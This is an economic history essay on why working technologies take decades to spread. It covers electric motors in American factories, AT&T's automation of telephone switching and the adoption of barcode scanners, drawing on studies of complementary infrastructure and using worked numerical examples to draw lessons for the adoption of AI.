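# Complementary infrastructure and the gap between what AI can do and where it is used

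## Why a working machine can wait decades: electric motors in factories

Many technologies work in a demonstration years before many people use them. The deployment gap is the distance between a capability's first demonstration and its routine use, measured in either time or amount of use. Much of the gap usually comes from missing complements, which are other things a technology needs before it is worth using, such as a standard, a payment system, a legal rule or a reorganised workplace. Artificial intelligence now has such a gap, and economists, AI companies and safety researchers disagree about how long it will last and whether the delay does any good. Economists' favourite historical comparison is American factories' switch from steam power to electricity.

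Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first ran machinery from an electric motor in 1883. From 1885, Frank Sprague offered reliable motors of more than one horsepower. Yet in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity that drove machinery in American factories, while steam engines made up about 80%. These dates and shares come from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a history that draws heavily on engineers' writings and meeting discussions from the time. The fuller series below uses the horsepower figures in Devine's earlier report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

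| Year | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | All machine drive (thousand horsepower) | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 16 | 5,848 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 475 | 9,853 | 5% |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 18,563 | 25% |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 29,394 | 53% |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 43,158 | 78% |
| 1939 | 44,827 | 52,055 | 86% |

The later rows somewhat overstate how much of the work electricity did because they show installed capacity. Factories that put a motor on every machine installed far more horsepower than they ever used at once.

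### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. Iron or steel shafts, typically three inches thick, hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the engine to these line shafts, then to shorter countershafts, then down to the machines. Machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of work. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory. Devine collected estimates that turning the shafts alone took from about one-third to three-quarters of the engine's output.

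The first factories to use electric drive kept nearly all of this. Their owners replaced the engine with a motor and belted it to the same shafts, so the friction, the idle turning and the rows of machines all stayed. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which drew its electricity from a dam upriver, one motor turned 1,200 looms. Small steam engines burned a lot of coal for the power they gave, so a small workshop could save money by buying current. A large plant with a large, efficient engine usually could not, unless it had cheap water power at some distance. Devine points out that manufacturers of the 1880s and 1890s did not see the change as the half-measure it appears in hindsight, because they already had the shafts, they knew the problems, and a motor meant changing only the front end of the system.

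During the 1890s some manufacturers went further and divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, an average of about 120 feet each. Each department could now start and stop independently. Shafts in different departments could also point in different directions, so the power system restricted the shape of the building less. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main block, a layout that would have been very difficult to power by belt from a single shaft.

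Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but few manufacturers would rebuild a factory for that saving, because energy was a small part of their costs. Devine puts the cost of energy for driving machinery at between 0.5% and 3% of the total cost of making a product, so the switch would have cut total cost by only 0.1% to 0.75%.

The last step was unit drive, with a motor on each machine and no shafts. It was hard to justify on the power bill alone. Machines in a group rarely all run at full load at once, so a shared motor need only cover their average load plus a margin. A motor on a single machine must meet that machine's peak load, so unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. The factory saved on shafting, the heavy roofs needed to carry it, and the labour of oiling and tightening belts. Devine judges that these savings and lower energy use probably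 often made unit drive slightly cheaper overall. But driving the machines was only a small part of total costs, perhaps a twentieth, so a slight saving hardly mattered.

The main gain was on the factory floor, where managers could arrange machines in the order of the work once the shafts were gone. Cranes could travel overhead in any part of the plant, lamps and skylights could go where the belts had been, and machines ran at a steadier speed without belts that slipped. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30%, sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

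That figure needs some caution because it rests on manufacturers' own estimates, presented at meetings where people who sold electrical equipment also spoke, and it has no comparison group of similar factories that kept their shafts. Still, it is so much larger than the coal saving that the point holds even if the estimates were far too high. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

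### Buildings, machine tools and cheap current

Engineers were already exchanging reports of gains like these in 1901, but unit drive became the most common arrangement only around the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay to factories that were old but still serviceable. Tearing down a sound multi-storey mill to get a better layout would have meant writing off shafting and other equipment that still earned money. Adding a few motors to the existing plant cost less, but the old equipment then limited what the motors could do. The full benefit came in new single-storey buildings, where materials moved in a line from one end to the other and the walls did not have to support overhead shafts. Manufacturers built many such plants in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

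The design of the machines was another obstacle. Toolmakers had always designed lathes and presses for belts and pulleys, and in 1901 they did not generally build them to connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range for motors, but one engineer complained that year that the machines needed to be completely redesigned for motors alone. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

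Cheap electricity arrived later than motors or designs, and a factory owner could do little about it. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought it from utilities for 57%. Utilities increasingly supplied alternating current after 1895, which let a few large stations serve a wide area, and steam turbines entered central stations around 1900. Larger turbines cost much less per unit of power, but turbines did not overtake steam engines until about 1917. David and Wright add that regulation of utilities largely moved from town governments to the states, which made it easier to raise capital for regional networks. From about 1914 to 1917, the rates utilities charged fell substantially in real terms. Some utilities also supplied expertise, since a factory that simply attached motors to its machines could not count on producing more.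 Detroit Edison, for example, announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation free of charge.

New buildings, redesigned tools, central power and engineering advice were all complements to the electric motor, and different people controlled them. Driving the machines was also tied to nearly every other job in the building, much like telephone switching in the later case of AT&T.

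### Two changes that pay only together

Suppose a factory owner is considering two changes (the numbers are invented). Putting a motor on every machine costs $6,000 a year, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. Moving to a new building with a better layout costs $5,000 a year on the same basis. Motors in the old building save $2,000 of coal a year. The new building with the old shafts brings in $2,000, because most of the machines still have to stand where the shafts can drive them. The two changes together bring in $20,000, because the owner can then arrange the machines in the order of the work. The table gives the change in yearly profit compared with doing nothing.

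| | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Shafts and belts | $0 | −$3,000 |
| Motor on each machine | −$4,000 | +$9,000 |

An owner who tries motors first loses $4,000 a year and may well conclude that electricity is overrated. Trying the new layout first loses $3,000, but making both changes earns $9,000.

What makes the two changes complements is that each raises the return to the other. Write V(m, l) for profit, where m is 1 if the factory has motors and 0 if not, and l is 1 if it has the new layout and 0 if not. The condition is

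V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0).

The left side is what motors add in the new layout, $12,000 in this example, and the right side is what they add in the old one, a loss of $4,000. Rearranging the terms shows that the new layout also adds more with motors than without them.

For the inequality to produce a long wait, each change must also lose money when made alone. If motors alone had earned even $1,000 a year, the owner would have bought them first, then found the new layout worth adding, and the factory would have reached the bottom right-hand corner of the table one profitable step at a time. Something like this happened in printing and clothing, where clean, steady, easily controlled power was worth paying for on its own. Even if each change alone lost money, an owner who could see the whole table and controlled everything in it would make both changes at once.

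So the wait must have had other causes, and there were at least two. One is the old building. A firm that must put up a new factory anyway will pay the $5,000 whichever layout it picks, so it gains $14,000 a year by choosing motors in a modern layout over shafts in an old-fashioned one, and the choice is easy. A firm with a sound old mill pays the $5,000 only if it switches, so it gains just $9,000. The other cause is a complement that someone else controls. Suppose there is no utility nearby, and the owner must run a private generating plant at an extra $10,000 a year. The $9,000 profit becomes a $1,000 loss, and the same motor becomes profitable again when a power line arrives.

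### When the gains arrived

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard comparison for computers in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David replied that the same had been true of electricity. His *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) restates the dates. Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. Electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical horsepower in manufacturing at the end of that decade, roughly 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. David dates the halfway mark to the 1920s, both for this overall share and for the motors that drove tools on the factory floor, which he considers the more significant measure. (Devine's figures put the overall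 share just past half by 1919.) On either count, electric motors did not supply most of the horsepower until nearly forty years after the first generating stations.

Productivity followed a similar timetable. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, David and Wright report, the difference was more than 5% a year. Economists call this measure total factor productivity, and it is meant to capture gains from using workers and equipment better rather than having more of them. The acceleration occurred in 13 of 14 major groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions. David found that the acceleration was strongly associated with the spread of unit drive.

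The labor market for American factories also changed in that decade. The First World War cut off mass immigration from Europe, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 then ended it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to the combination of electrification and these labor market changes. Estimates of electrification's share of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth, including one by David, range from a quarter to a half, which is large for a single technology but leaves at least half of the growth to other causes.

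Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity and computing are the usual examples. David argued that such a technology needs new plant, new skills, new forms of organisation, new kinds of legal property, new regulation and new habits of mind, and that these typically take decades to assemble. Computers seem to have spread faster than electric drive, which took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory horsepower. Computers took 18 years to cover a similar range as a share of the services of all business equipment. But the end point for computers is an extrapolation, and David objects to the comparison anyway because the computer figure includes improvements in quality and the horsepower figure does not.

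National figures of this kind show adoption and productivity rising late and roughly together, but they cannot distinguish between two kinds of delay, a distinction that matters for any comparison with AI. Factories may have installed motors and gained little from them for years, until they had reorganised, or the factories that installed motors may have gained soon, while most had not yet installed them. Telling these apart requires records for individual factories, and the manuscript returns of the federal manufacturing census for the period no longer exist.

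### The cotton mills of North Carolina

In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) avoided the problem by using the published reports of North Carolina's labour department, which listed individual factories. The best data cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Over that period, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%, while the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%.

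Electrified mills were about 13% more productive per worker than the others, but better-run mills may have been quicker to electrify, so the raw difference proves little. Damron's main estimate comes from the equation

productivity of mill i in year t = α + β × Electric(i,t) + mill effect(i) + year effect(t) + error,

where Electric is 1 once a mill uses electricity and 0 before. The mill effect absorbs whatever was permanently different about a mill, such as a good site, and the year effect absorbs whatever hit all mills at once, such as the price of cotton. What remains in β is the change in a mill that electrified, set against the change over the same years in mills that did not. It comes to a gain of about 10% in output per worker and 9% in total factor productivity. A mill that electrified in the same year that it hired a better manager could still mislead the equation, since a new manager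 is not a permanent feature of the mill. But most of the raw difference survives the test.

Damron then looked for the source of the gain. Electrified mills had more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but this explains only a little of it. They were no more likely to run a night shift and did not switch to more valuable products. That leaves the arrangement of the work, which can only be inferred because the state's reports did not record it. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 10% more per worker than mills with none, while mills that used electricity alongside steam or water differed from mills with none by about 1%, too little to distinguish from zero. This pattern supports the inference and matches the two-by-two example. However, the comparison is between different mills and does not correct for permanent differences between them, and the all-electric mills may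 have been newer or better in other ways.

Damron found that mills running on steam were more likely to switch to electricity than mills running on water, whose power cost little once the wheel was in place. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to be electric than those more than 70 kilometres away, but this advantage disappeared beyond 30 kilometres. Corporations electrified more than partnerships or sole owners, mainly because they had more capital. After 1915, the great majority of new mills used electricity. Of the 19 that opened without it after 1919, three had bought an existing factory and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. In Massachusetts, where the textile industry was older, cotton mills bought 41% of their power as electricity in 1929, compared with 77% in North Carolina.

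This only partly fits the story of a long-delayed payoff. The mills that electrified did considerably better, which Damron says makes the slow spread of electricity "even more puzzling". The estimate averages over all the years after a mill switched, so it does not show how soon the gain came. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) addresses the timing directly with data by industry and county. It finds that gains in output per worker were rapid and lasting, and that new investment and reorganisation followed quickly. The paper presents this as a break with the established account, and it does weaken one version of that account, in which firms buy the new technology and then get poor returns for years. Economists now call that pattern a productivity J-curve and look for it in firms that adopt AI.

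Most of the delay seems to have come before the purchase, while factories had no power line, no capital or no reason to scrap a building that still worked. This reading is compatible with David's dates and his emphasis on complements, but it places the waiting at a different stage. However, by 1905 engineers had spent two decades learning how to lay out an electric factory, and a mill owner in North Carolina could buy the results. Neither the North Carolina records nor the accounts of Devine's enthusiastic witnesses can show how an ordinary manufacturer would have fared with the motors of 1890.

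Electric drive took some 26 years from the first factory to use it to reach a quarter of American machine capacity, then only ten more to pass half. This history raises two questions about AI. The first is what is missing when a capable system goes unused, how long the missing pieces take to arrive, and what ends the wait. The second, on which safety researchers disagree, is whether the wait helps. It may provide a safety window, the time between a capability's appearance and its wide use in which people can prepare safeguards, defences or rules. It may also create an overhang, meaning things existing AI systems can do but people do not yet use them for, which could come into use suddenly once an obstacle is removed.

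## Telephone switching at AT&T: one task that touched all the others

Many factory owners had to wait for a power line or a redesigned lathe that someone else controlled. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, controlled nearly everything it needed to automate its exchanges, but automating them still took decades. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical telephone switch in March 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reconstructs this history from company archives, newspapers and census records.

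Before the dial, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. This worked well in a small town, but n subscribers have n(n−1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. In a large city, one operator usually took the request and passed it to a second, who rang the other party, and sometimes a third had to link them. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half its workers were operators. In a 1930 memorandum, the company warned that if growth continued, it would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years.

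The switch of 1889 could not have solved this. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no real saving and no better service. Its engineers tested almost continuously from 1907, and the machines took about another decade to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917 headquarters began advising its regional companies to automate local calls in large cities, and its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. Counted from 1917, the deployment gap was about sixty years, rather than the ninety counted from 1889. Dial telephones made up 32% of the network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, so most of the change took little more than twenty years and the rest took almost forty.

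### Obstacles that AT&T did not have

AT&T did not have the problems that often make firms adopt a machine late. It could spread the cost over an enormous business and raise capital easily. It also knew about the technology, because its engineers had inspected automatic exchanges run by independent telephone companies in Chicago, Dayton and elsewhere in 1904. Its subsidiary Western Electric made its equipment, so it did not depend on an outside supplier. Feigenbaum and Gross also credit AT&T with a powerful central management. This is less convincing, because the regional companies decided when to convert each exchange, and headquarters had to win over managers who doubted the machines' reliability and the promised savings.

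AT&T was also a regulated monopoly from 1913. Regulators set telephone rates to limit its return on capital, and a company that must hand its savings to customers has less reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this regulation instead favoured switching machines, since AT&T could cite the investment when it asked for higher rates. Newspapers often reported a rate increase along with the arrival of dial service. And if regulators fixed the profit margin, AT&T could earn more only by serving more customers, which manual switchboards made difficult. Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones under different rules, took about as long to automate. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while in Australia the dates were 1912 and 1991.

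The foreign comparison is good evidence against blaming American regulation, but weaker evidence about monopoly, because the postal services presumably had little competition either, and some of AT&T's independent rivals had automatic exchanges at least fifteen years before Norfolk. Feigenbaum and Gross admit that the effect of competition is hard to settle, but they suspect it would have slowed automation by dividing the market. They cite a study in which cement plants with more competitors were less likely to buy fuel-efficient kilns.

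### What had to change with the switch

AT&T had designed its whole service around operators, who did much more for the business than connect calls.

| Part of the business | With operators | What dial service required |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and directories | An exchange name and four digits, spoken aloud | Numbers that a caller could dial, printed in new directories |
| Subscribers' equipment | A telephone without a dial | A new telephone for every subscriber, and links to offices' private switchboards |
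| Exchanges | Manual switchboards | New machines and wiring, sometimes a new building, and equipment to connect with exchanges still run by hand |
| Billing | The operator timed the call and wrote a ticket | Another way to monitor calls and record charges |
| Help, information and emergencies | The operator who answered every call | Separate arrangements for each |
| Staffing | Large teams of operators | Temporary operators before the change, then fewer operators and new maintenance staff |
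| Costs and prices | Mainly wages, which rose with the number of calls | Mainly equipment, with new accounts and regulators' approval for new rates |

The numbering problem was easy to overlook and might have stopped dial service. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, but a dial had only ten numbered positions. AT&T assigned letters to the numbers so that a caller could dial the start of the exchange's name and then the remaining digits.

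Customers had to learn to dial, and AT&T taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and in-person demonstrations. Some resented doing the operator's work, and some businesses may have hired secretaries to make their calls. The loss of operators' jobs drew steady press coverage, government reports and eventually congressional hearings.

With experience, AT&T made all this routine. Planning and installation in a town took several years, but the changeover itself took a few minutes. Technicians usually did it at midnight on a Saturday, cutting the wires to the switchboards and connecting the machines.

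Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the main obstacle was the connection between switching and the rest of the business. They reject the explanation that operators' jobs combined several tasks that were hard to separate, because the telephone companies did separate them and gave the leftover tasks to other workers.

### A model of an integral task

Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an integral task, meaning one that interacts with nearly every other task in the organisation, so that automating it means changing the others too. In their model a firm carries out n activities. Each activity has a task of its own and also uses one shared task, which here is call switching. The firm can do any task by hand or pay a fixed cost θ to automate it. The cost of activity i, per unit of output, is

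g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β × match(i).

Here γ₀ is 1 if the firm has automated the shared task and 0 if not, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Automating either task saves ½α. The last term is a further saving of β when both tasks are manual or both are automated. The total cost of a unit of output is n times the sum of the g(i), where the extra n represents the complexity of running many activities together.

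Take invented values of n = 4, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

| What the firm automates | Cost per activity | Cost per unit of output | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 12.8 | 0 |
| The shared task only | 0.85 | 13.6 | θ |
| All five tasks | 0.50 | 8.0 | 5θ |

Automating the shared task alone saves 0.15 per activity but loses the 0.2 that came from matching, so it raises costs even if the machine is free. The same holds whenever β is greater than ½α. Automating everything cuts the unit cost to 8.0, but the firm must pay for five changes at once.

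Whether automating everything is worthwhile depends on the size of the market. Suppose customers buy M − P units at price P. A monopolist's maximum profit before fixed costs is (M − c)²/4, where c is the unit cost. With M = 20, automating everything raises this profit from about 13 to 36, enough to pay for five changes costing up to 4.6 each. With M = 40, the firm could pay up to about 14.2 for each change. A firm in a small market therefore stays manual until the machines get cheaper or better, or the market grows, and then changes everything at once.

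The result depends on β, the value of matching. If β is less than ½α, the shared task is the best one to automate, because a single purchase saves money in every activity. A shared task is therefore not always slow to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate β for AT&T, so the argument that it was large relies on the archives and the long list of changes.

### What happened to the workforce

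Feigenbaum and Gross could not measure most of those changes directly, so they looked for evidence of them in who the telephone companies employed. They combined an AT&T list of conversion dates in large cities with dates from more than 26,000 newspaper pages, then matched the dates to individual census records for 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940. The main sample has 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, most of which would have converted all at once. By the 1940 census, 261 of the sample cities had converted.

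The method is essentially the one Damron used for the cotton mills, applied to cities that converted rather than mills that electrified. Here b is the effect of conversion on the logarithm of the number of workers in an occupation. Additional controls allow each state to follow its own path over time and larger and smaller cities to grow differently. The table gives the estimates of b as approximate percentages.

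| Telephone workers | Estimate of b | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|
| Operators (women) | −0.443 | −36% |
| Clerks (women) | +0.100 | +11% |
| Electricians (men) | −0.108 | −10% |
| Electrical engineers (men) | +0.130 | +14% |
| Mechanics (men) | +0.069 | +7% |
| Managers | +0.088 | +9% |
| All telephone workers | −0.262 | −23% |

Feigenbaum and Gross describe the fall in operators as nearly 50%, but their estimate of −0.443 in logs implies a fall of about 36%. The companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and those who remained were about a year and a half older on average. The number of workers per manager fell by about 13, compared with a sample average of 22.

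Replacing operators would not obviously have required more engineers, clerks and managers, so the increases in those jobs fit a wider reorganisation. The smaller estimates are less certain. With one alternative statistical method, the increase in clerks drops to 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the fall in operators and the rise in mechanics remain. The regressions also cover only what happened once a city converted, so they cannot show that the need for these changes had held conversion back.

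The public alarm about jobs was partly justified. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) found that later groups of young women were no less likely to work, because clerical and service jobs grew. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

### Why small towns waited longest

By the 1920s AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, but it converted the large cities first.

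| First conversion | Number of cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 116,800 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 43,900 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,400 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,100 |
| None by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,100 |

Of the fifty largest cities in the sample, 98% had at least one automatic exchange by 1940. The share was 31% for those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% for the rest. Part of this gap comes from the measure, since a big city with many exchanges counted as automated as soon as it converted one. Cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert clearly earlier or later than others, so a general shortage of labour does not explain the order in which cities converted.

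Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay in small towns to how the cost of manual switching grew. They assume that cost rises with the number of possible connections, which for Q subscribers is roughly Q²/2. If automation cuts the cost per connection from c to c′, it saves (c − c′)Q²/2, so a town with a tenth of the subscribers gets only a hundredth of the saving. Costs probably rose less steeply than that, because operators handled actual calls rather than possible ones, and nationally the number of calls grew more slowly than the number of telephones between 1902 and 1937. But small towns would still come last as long as costs rose faster than the number of subscribers. In 1940 more than 43% of Americans lived in rural areas, and Catalina had about 2,000 residents when its exchange was automated. The Depression and wartime limits on copper also interrupted the work, but too briefly to explain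 a delay of decades.

Some independent companies installed Strowger's switches in small rural exchanges early on, because a village with few calls could not easily staff a switchboard day and night, and the machine let it offer service at all hours. AT&T's order of conversion reflects what its own network stood to gain, and another company with the same switch could reasonably start with small exchanges.

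### Technologies that needed little else to change

Hybrid corn spread quickly wherever the seed suited local conditions, because farmers could plant it without changing much else. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread quickly in the mid-twentieth century and greatly improved public health without much change in how doctors worked. Feigenbaum and Gross use these cases to argue that an important technology does not always need a new system around it. The same is true of some automation, such as washing machines, which took over a task that few others depended on.

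*Power and Prediction*, by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, makes a similar distinction for AI. A point solution improves an existing task without changing the work around it, while a system solution is worthwhile only if other procedures change too. Their example of a point solution, in VentureBeat's *How AI adoption has yet to reveal its real potential*, is the software that predicts financial fraud from Verafin, a Canadian company Nasdaq bought for $2.75 billion. Banks were already trying to predict fraud, so they could switch to a better prediction with little reorganisation.

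In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb consider a hospital system that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients better than doctors do. A doctor can order a cheap stress test or go straight to catheterisation, an invasive procedure that costs about seven times as much but gives a definite answer. In their illustrative figures, doctors and administrators agree on the stress test when a patient has a 15% chance of a heart attack. If better predictions identify patients with a 50% chance, doctors still prefer to start with the stress test, while administrators would rather skip it. The hospital may then need new billing or liability rules to settle a disagreement that didn't come up when predictions were less accurate. Its managers may decide that the improvement is not worth the conflict.

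*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models this mechanism. In a shop, for example, one employee recommends products and another decides what to stock. Without AI, the first always recommends the best-seller, so the second knows what to order. Suppose the best-seller is right for 60% of customers, and a sale requires both a good recommendation and the item in stock. An AI system that recommends the right product to everyone adds no sales by itself, because the shop does not stock what the other 40% want. If the two employees can coordinate, every customer buys. The shop can use the AI without this coordination if the two decisions hardly depend on each other, but the eventual gain is larger when they are closely linked.

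### How far one company's history applies

AT&T is only one case, and Feigenbaum and Gross chose it partly because it took so long, so it cannot show how often integral tasks cause delays. They find a close parallel in the US Internal Revenue Service. When it began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it also needed a new system for identifying taxpayers, and it moved work from local branches to central offices. Barcode scanners and cash machines also required changes well beyond the task they automated.

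There is now some direct evidence that AI use is also related to how tasks fit together. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) combined ratings of which work tasks suit AI with data on how people use Anthropic's models. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. Workflows with the same share of suitable steps used AI for less of the work when those steps were scattered. These are correlations, and a language model supplied the order of the steps for many occupations, but the patterns also appear in business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order themselves.

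In their explanation, links between tasks can cause sudden change as well as delay. Suppose an AI system finds data, analyses it and drafts a report, and a person checks only the report. Giving the analysis back to a person would break this chain and add another check, so a firm may leave it to the AI even if a person would do it better. While the AI is unreliable, long chains fail too often to be useful, and small improvements change little. Once it is reliable enough, the firm hands over several steps together. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses a different argument to reach a similar result, that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly.

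AI also differs from a telephone switch in ways that could shorten the wait. AT&T had to put machinery in every exchange and a new telephone in every home, whereas a firm can often use an AI system over the internet. A small firm may still face a large fixed cost in fitting the system to its records and procedures. More important, Strowger's machine could only connect calls, so people had to redesign billing, numbering and assistance around it. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, might do part of the surrounding work itself.

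Most current tests of AI provide little evidence on whether it can. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and the memories of former employees, and some of them conflict or are confidential. They found that only 118 of 522 prominent AI benchmarks claimed to include any such organisational difficulty, and that work with colleagues was almost absent.

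## Barcode scanners and cash machines: shared standards, payment networks and customer habits

AT&T owned both the exchanges and the telephones, so it could decide when to change them together. Supermarkets and their suppliers had no common owner. Checkout scanners and product codes they could read were each useful only with the other, so in the early 1970s neither side had much reason to go first.

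Economists call this a two-sided network effect, because each side gains more as more of the other side takes part. Payment standards for AI agents face a similar standoff. The economist Emek Basker put the cost of an early scanning system for a supermarket with several checkouts at $300,000 in 1982 dollars, a figure that appears in Basker and Simcoe (2020), in *Upstream, Downstream*, a history and statistical study of the code. Spread over ten years without interest, that is $30,000 a year. Suppose the system would save $40,000 a year if every product carried a code (this number is invented). If a share q of products carry one, the shop's yearly gain is

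40,000q − 30,000,

so scanning pays only once q passes 75%. At 50% the shop loses $10,000 a year, and at 90% it gains $6,000. A manufacturer can do the same kind of sum with s, the share of its sales that go through scanning shops. If q and s both start at zero, nobody moves, even if everyone would be better off with both at 100%. The factory owner in the earlier example could get out of this by changing the motors and the building together, but a grocer cannot print its suppliers' labels.

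### How grocers and manufacturers agreed on a code

Equipment makers first tried to work with one supermarket chain at a time. Sylvania tested a scanner with Stop & Shop, and RCA approached Kroger about a laser scanner that read a bull's-eye symbol. According to a history by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the obstacle was that products had no standard code.

A committee of manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers designed the Universal Product Code in the early 1970s, without government oversight. The code consisted of two five-digit numbers. A central council sold the first number to a manufacturer for a one-time fee, and the manufacturer assigned the second to each product, size and flavour. The shop's own computer matched the code to a price. A supermarket in Troy, Ohio, made the first sale with the code in June 1974.

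The council believed the system would sustain itself once 75% of grocery labels carried a code and 8,000 supermarkets had scanners. Labeling and scanner installation moved toward those thresholds at very different speeds.

| Date | Codes on products | Scanners in shops |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1975 | On half of supermarket items, by volume | About 30 stores scanning |
| 1976 | 4,412 manufacturer registrations | 78 installations |
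| 1980 | On more than 90% of grocery products | Still before the main speed-up, which began around 1981 |
| 1984 | | About 10,000 installations, or 8% of grocery stores |

Manufacturers adopted barcodes before shops did, even though they expected shops to get most of the benefit. Registration cost them between a couple of hundred dollars and a little over $10,000, depending on the firm's revenue, and covered up to 100,000 products. They also had to redesign their labels and sometimes buy better printing equipment, but all this was much cheaper than fitting out a supermarket. Manufacturers also feared that, without an industry standard, each large chain might make its suppliers print a different symbol. A manufacturer that expected to print codes eventually was better off with one code than with several.

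The standard therefore ended the standoff by giving manufacturers a reason to print codes while almost no shops had scanners. This raised the share of products with codes in every shop in the country. Scanner use sped up after labelling had passed the council's threshold for products, and probably before scanner adoption had passed the threshold for shops.

Even then, most shops put off buying scanners. Installing them usually meant rebuilding the front of the store, so the most likely buyers were new stores and old ones already due for renovation. Factory owners had similarly kept old mills that were still sound. Large chains adopted scanners sooner than the average grocer, and by the end of 1984 about half of Kroger's stores and a third of Safeway's had them.

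The early gain was also modest. Basker's 2012 study found that labour productivity in grocery stores rose by 4.5% in the first years after a store installed scanners. For a store with a wage bill of $1 million (again an invented figure), that is worth about $43,000 a year, so the $300,000 system would take seven years to pay for itself. This estimate leaves out other benefits, such as better sales records. Stores that sold more packaged goods gained more, as expected, since fresh produce rarely carried a code.

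### Evidence that each side was waiting for the other

The dates in the table fit a standoff, but they could also fit a simpler explanation, that scanners were expensive and gradually got better. Basker and Simcoe looked for more specific evidence of a standoff in the records of some 779,300 manufacturing firms between 1975 and 1992. They had no data on scanners outside the grocery trade, so they used an indirect measure. For a fruit canner, for example, they calculated how far registration had spread in other industries that sell through grocery shops, such as salad dressing, tobacco and magazines. A fruit canner has little direct interest in whether magazines carry codes, but coded magazines give grocers another reason to buy scanners.

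When this measure rose by one standard deviation, a firm's chance of registering in a given year roughly doubled, from 0.34% to 0.67%. Controlling for lasting differences between industries and for each industry's growth reduced the estimate by about 30%, but it remained clearly above zero. Firms might also have been copying one another. Registrations by other manufacturers in the same postal area made no difference, which is evidence against copying neighbours but doesn't rule out copying within a trade.

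Grocery stores were 23% more likely to install scanners if barcode registrations in the industries supplying their mix of goods were one standard deviation higher. Among stores that installed scanners by 1984, the same difference raised the yearly chance of installing them by only 3%. Barcode coverage therefore explains which stores installed scanners better than it explains how long they waited, and the wait matters most for a deployment gap.

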